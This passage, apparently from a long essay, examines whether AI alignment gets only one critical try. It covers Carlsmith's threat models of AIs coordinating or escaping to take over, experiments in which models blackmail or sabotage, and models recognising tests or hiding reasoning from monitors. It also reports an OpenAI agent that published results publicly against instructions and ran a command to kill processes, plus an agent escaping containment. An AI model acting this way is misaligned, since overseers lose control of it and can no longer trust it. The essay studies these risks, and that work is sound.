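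The examples suggest a stronger conclusion than the steps support. Germany also had only one try at invading France, and it won. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the first critical try, points out that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in less dangerous conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. He adds that every sip from a bottle of water is a critical try at not being poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Having only one try makes failure permanent, but how likely failure is depends on the fourth step.

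### How much earlier trials can teach

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often slides between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second, and expected people to learn a lot. Sam Marks, now a researcher at Anthropic, commented that the phrase "first critical try" plays down trial and error on less dangerous systems. He noted that AIs may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to study the problem.

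Yudkowsky answers in *Irretrievability* that people do learn from earlier trials, but may not learn enough. For example, NASA would have lost the Mars Observer sooner if it had known less, but it still lost the spacecraft. "AGI Ruin" doesn't claim that nothing carries over from earlier trials either, although it is so pessimistic about what does carry over that it's understandable Christiano read it that way.

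Yudkowsky thinks the jump to superintelligence is much larger than the jump from NASA's vacuum chambers to space, and that AI developers understand their systems far less than NASA understood its probe. He also compares testing an AI to lending someone ten dollars to see whether you can trust them with a billion. The person may not have changed, but they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. A valve on the probe can't do this, so AI is in one respect a harder case.

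Marks restated his view in a comment under *Irretrievability*. He accepts that there will be critical tries and that each new level of AI capability carries some risk of irrecoverable disaster. But he expects preparation with weaker AIs to reduce that risk substantially. Developers can use them to study alignment and ways of controlling AI, to strengthen society's defences, and to do some of the alignment research. How much this helps depends partly on how much time people have and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones.

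As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose people must get through five new levels of capability before they can safely hand the problem over to trustworthy AIs. With a 10 per cent risk of disaster at each level, they have a 59 per cent chance of getting through all five (0.9⁵). If preparation cuts the risk at each level to 2 per cent, their chance rises to 90 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks that disaster is close to certain with present methods and that the preparation Marks describes would barely change this.

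They disagree about how much knowledge would be sufficient for AI, which neither has measured. Marks is right that historical examples can't settle this. The Mars Observer shows that even a large body of knowledge can be insufficient, but not how much AI would require. Marks gives reasons to expect useful lessons from weaker systems, but he doesn't show that those lessons will be good enough.

### Carlsmith's four cases

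Carlsmith also asks whether a first critical try has to happen. He ties it to a decisive strategic advantage, which an AI, or a set of AIs, has if it could disempower humanity by trying. He distinguishes four cases of this advantage, some of which people may be able to avoid.

An AI has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. Carlsmith thinks we should try to prevent any AI from gaining one, by spreading power widely enough and improving defences fast enough that the rest of the world can always stop any one system.

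But the rest of the world may need powerful AIs to do so. If AIs run its cyber defences, supervise other AIs and control its weapons, they may be able to take over together. If they can also organise the attempt, they have what Carlsmith calls a *coordination* advantage. People might prevent this by relying more on defences that are not AI agents, or by denying the AIs private ways to communicate. He thinks both would be difficult with highly superintelligent systems.

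AIs could also overwhelm people without coordinating. They have a *short-term correlation* advantage if humanity would lose when enough of them separately tried to gain power within a short period. A war might give many of them the opportunity at once, or one AI's attempt might encourage others to try. Cutting off their communications beforehand would not prevent this, so Carlsmith considers it harder to avoid than coordination.

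If AIs had a *long-term correlation* advantage, humanity would lose even if their attempts were spread over a long period. One AI might escape onto servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere six months later. This would be worse for humanity than the short-term case, because the AIs would not have to choose to act so close together in time. But it is easier to avoid, because people have time to deal with the first escape before the second.

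Yudkowsky argues that even if a plan has AIs restrain one another, people get only one try at the plan as a whole. He also expects those AIs to agree among themselves to leave humans out. He compares such safeguards to an aeroplane's wings, which hold it up but don't remove its weight.

Carlsmith's distinctions still weaken the third step of the argument. If no single AI can take over, people can survive a serious attempt by a very capable one and learn from it. The attempt would provide evidence from real conditions, which no laboratory test can. But this requires AIs to fail separately, and companies run huge numbers of copies of the same few models, so a fault in one copy of a model is likely to be in all the others.

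### Whether good behaviour carries over

Experiments on current models can show how far alignment training carries over to smaller changes in conditions than gaining the power to take over, but they can't settle how an AI would behave if it had that power. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) put a model into fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials.

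They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI resisted temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Using examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. But training this close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate, broader audits, and mainly made the problem harder to detect.

The team did better with training material that looked much less like the test. In these conversations a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on 85 million tokens (small pieces of text) of dilemmas similar to the test had cut the rate to about 1 per cent. Three million tokens of the advice conversations worked as well on the original test, and the model trained on them also did better on the broader audit.

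Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after training it on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, where it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have missed this.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This supports Marks's claim that weaker AIs can do useful alignment research, at least where a good test for the failure already exists.

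Other findings are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), who leads the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over well and others don't. But developers have to test the model outside the training contexts to learn which kinds carry over, and they can't do that for a first critical try.

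New failures also keep appearing. A year after the original blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Marks can fairly point out that researchers found these while they were still survivable, though Yudkowsky can reply that fixing the known failures had not removed others that researchers had yet to find.

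All these experiments involve fairly small changes, from one test to another or from one model to a somewhat larger one. Kutasov and colleagues say that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale, and that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025) that he considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

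### AIs that recognise tests

A developer might try to get around the problem by staging a fake opportunity for an AI to take over. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". A good enough fake would be a safe substitute for one, but it has to convince the AI, and models are getting better at recognising tests.

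*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked up to five questions about whether each record came from a test and averaged the answers into a score. Given one random record of each kind, the models gave the test record the higher score between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model in the study did better than the older ones.

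The models were answering a direct question, so the study doesn't show how often they think about being tested when nobody asks, or whether they then behave differently. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals that models use to represent being tested, and this changed how safely the models acted. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to judge the alignment of one leading model because the model so often said that it was being tested.

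When an AI says that it recognises a test, evaluators are at least warned. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. An AI could therefore recognise a test without showing it in anything evaluators read. Lindsey's team is developing methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly, which would help if those methods work on stronger models.

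Because an AI may recognise a test, good results are less informative than bad ones. If an AI tries to seize power in a staged test, its developers have learned something important, even if it suspected that the opportunity was fake. If it behaves well, it may have safe goals, it may have recognised the test, or it may not yet be capable enough to see what it could gain. Testing AIs through near-human levels, as Hanson proposed, can therefore reveal many of the dangerous ones, but it can't show that an AI that passes would behave well if it had a real opportunity to take over.

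## Releasing AI in steps and learning from each one

Developers can only run tests they have thought of, and users do things that no tester anticipated. So developers also learn about an AI by releasing it and watching what goes wrong. In iterative deployment, they release successively stronger AI systems and use what they learn from each release to make the next one safer.

Wide use also reveals rare faults. If an AI does something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A million tasks for real customers will produce about ten cases, but each one harms a customer before developers can learn from it.

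A company deploys AI iteratively only if what it learns from one model can change its plans for the next. If it would launch the next model on the same day regardless, it is just selling products. Testing before release is also different from iterative deployment, because the developer chooses the situations. Internal use falls between testing and release. Employees give the AI real work, but there are few of them, and the developer can watch closely and stop quickly. OpenAI counts limited internal use as an early step in iterative deployment. The developer learns a good deal from it, but the public gets no experience of the system.

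### OpenAI's argument from continuity

OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for releasing AI in steps. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) to arrive suddenly, with systems going from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that happened, developers could learn little about AGI from today's systems and could only practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and society has time to adapt.

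OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2, a text generator, as an example of the old approach. It announced the model in February 2019 but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for things like fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Miles Brundage, who worked on that release and later left OpenAI, objected publicly that the statement rewrote history. He argued that OpenAI had practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2 by releasing it in stages and sharing what it learned at each one, and that nobody had needed to believe in a sudden AGI to think this sensible. He also thought it was wrong to call the caution excessive just because the model later proved harmless. He worried that OpenAI would now demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything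 back.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, takes a similar view of GPT-2. In his view, the staged release meant OpenAI could still stop while it tested the theory that nothing bad would happen. Brundage seems right about the history, and OpenAI has since changed its wording to be slightly closer to his account. The passage Mowshowitz quoted at the time reads "didn't release the model", while the version now on OpenAI's website reads "initially didn't release".

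Mowshowitz supports releasing models in steps for now, but doubts that progress is as continuous as OpenAI assumes. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 (OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length) and the research agent Deep Research as possible jumps. He most fears a jump where safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous. The two could easily coincide, because an AI that gets better at deceiving people is both harder to check and able to do more damage. OpenAI partly allows for this in its statement, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

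Releasing AI in steps could fail even if progress were perfectly smooth. An AI's skill at avoiding detection could grow by the same small amount with each release, and one release would still be the first that its overseers failed to catch.

### When trial and error breaks down

Iterative deployment works only if developers can see a failure, people survive it, and somebody can reverse it. The next system must also be similar enough for the lesson to apply, and developers must have time to fix the problem before that system arrives.

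John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if trial and error can handle AI alignment, people will probably survive anyway. In that case, customers will complain about faults, engineers will record them, and companies will fix them for commercial reasons. This is close to Hanson's view of product friendliness. But Wentworth concludes that anyone worried about extinction should focus on the faults this process misses.

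Some faults are hard to see because developers have accidentally rewarded hiding them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers write software that fails without sending a message, so the executive sees fewer errors even though customers have as many problems as before. Wentworth thinks training an AI on human approval has the same effect. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp a ball, but it learned to hold itself in front of the ball so that it seemed to the human judge to be grasping it. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users came from similar training.

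Other faults stay hidden because nobody asks the right question. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works, and its owner shares the plans online without asking whether the design could also be used to make a bomb. If it can, nobody can take the plans back. The AI might have pointed this out if asked to list the dangers, but people would often lack the knowledge to check such a list, and a malicious AI could leave things off it.

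Open-weight models raise the same difficulty, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, so Mowshowitz thinks a developer can move faster with a closed model and still act responsibly. But open models follow the leading ones so closely that a closed release gives the world only a short trial before a similar model is available that nobody can withdraw. The leaks that Hanson welcomed make this trial shorter.

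Some harms take too long to appear for developers to catch them between releases. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test could have shown what decades of exposure would do to people. AI developers may have only months before the next generation of AI arrives. If a new generation arrives every year and finding and fixing a fault takes six months, they have six months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, a new generation arrives every six months and they have no time to spare, unless AI also helps them find and fix faults faster.

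A commenter on Wentworth's post added that even a slow takeoff allows only a limited number of tries, and that the problem changes from one try to the next as the AIs become more capable.

Another commenter objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it could work to any degree, so more research might make the difference between disaster and survival. Wentworth replied that such borderline cases are rare, and that he puts the chance of trial and error failing to align AGI close to 100 per cent. His examples don't justify that figure, because they show how trial and error can fail but not how often it will. Trial and error did eventually work on leaded petrol, which the last country stopped selling for cars in 2021, nearly a century after it first went on sale.

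### The model OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this method worked. The company gave some employees access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods, and monitored what it did. The model soon took unauthorised actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. When it was told to post an experiment's results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, it also published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another task it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions.

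OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the model's work as a whole, since a series of steps can add up to something forbidden even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. The company then restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious breach of the safeguards.

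This is good evidence for iteration, because real work revealed faults that tests had missed, and OpenAI fixed them before giving more people access. OpenAI learned of the faults from a small group of its own staff, so the case supports deployment in steps more than release to the public.

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but that could not fully undo the leak. Other people in a public contest to train a small language model had already seen the technique and used it to set several records. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also used it and credited the source. The technique was harmless, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had been dangerous.

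OpenAI also rated the misbehaviour that its new safeguards missed as low severity. In one case, the model ran a command to kill every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out. Rating that incident by the damage it did makes it look less serious than it was.

The case doesn't refute the argument that people get only one try. This model could not have taken over, so OpenAI could risk letting its faults happen in order to discover them. In the task involving private solutions, the model also explained what it was doing, both to the user and in its written reasoning. Developers will find it much harder to learn from a model that conceals its intentions.

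The repairs did not end OpenAI's problems with its agents, though the lessons from July may have made later incidents rarer or milder. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes a separate incident in which agents spent two months posting on a German wiki. In September 2026 the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from the environment meant to contain it.

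### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence Inc., by contrast, originally planned to make a safe superintelligence its first product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they called it a "straight-shot" laboratory. With nothing else to sell, it could avoid competing over products and keep commercial pressure away from its safety work.

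The plan removes some of the incentives for a developer to be careless, but it also removes most of the customers who would notice the developer's mistakes. Sutskever later gave more weight to the second point. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a company going straight for superintelligence would release it gradually, and that he now thought it more important for people to see AI early. He said powerful AI is hard to imagine, so developers have to show it to people. He also noted that aircraft and the Linux operating system had become safer because people used them, found faults and corrected them.

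The company had no product at the time, and Sutskever said that he still saw merit in going straight to superintelligence but that the plan could change. So he and OpenAI no longer disagreed about whether to release AI gradually, only about how capable the first release should be. That difference matters because, if the first release is already superintelligent, the developer can still add users in steps, but the dangerous increase in capability has happened before anyone outside the company has used the system.

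### Models that stay inside

OpenAI and Anthropic still release new models, but their most powerful ones may now go unreleased. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these unreleased models can be released safely. The models had reportedly been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors.

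Employees were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports that last claim, since unreleased models carried it out, according to Axios.

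Holding back a dangerous model can be part of iterative deployment. Mowshowitz thinks the method is good only if developers also use it to work out when to stop, and OpenAI's 2025 statement allowed for restricting a risky model to trusted users or releasing only the tools the model had made. But if a company keeps using and improving such models internally, the public sees fewer steps. The next model the company releases may then be a much larger jump for everyone else, which is the discontinuity OpenAI wanted to avoid. Outsiders also lose the chance to find faults that employees have missed.

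### Agreed limits

Some of OpenAI's leaders had begun calling for slower progress by then. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

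They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. If a model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for this measure eight days earlier. He expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity (another name for loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to monitoring written reasoning.

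Loss is hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models both give the correct word a probability of 25 per cent. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50 per cent, its average loss is 0.69, half as large, although it predicts the word equally well. Measuring loss per character on the same text would correct this.

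Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's own loss figures, but his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) raises deeper problems. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Ifeng, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

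Developers could also make a model's loss look worse by changing how they train it, without making it less capable. And a limit on the first stage of training would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

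Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, roughly estimates how much a limit on perplexity alone would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best open models overall. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. In the earlier example, where doubled speed left developers no time to spare, this would restore their six months, but capability would keep rising while they looked for a better way to monitor AI.

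Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that could supply some of these details. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the law's main elements include outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei wants these rules in addition to legal liability, which he thinks can't ensure safety by itself.

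Hanson suggested in 2008 that developers who took the danger seriously would build AI slowly enough to track its progress. Altman and Brockman want much the same thing, since their first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Hanson expected each developer to slow down once convinced of the danger, while OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. OpenAI said its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Hanson's idea of rivals buying shares in one another would reduce that cost, because a company that paused would still profit from its competitors' progress.

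A shared limit also relies less on each project leader's judgement, Hanson's main worry, but only if it binds leaders who don't believe in the danger. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Delaying it until monitoring improves may be easier than stopping it for good, but somebody would still have to find every project capable of crossing the limit.
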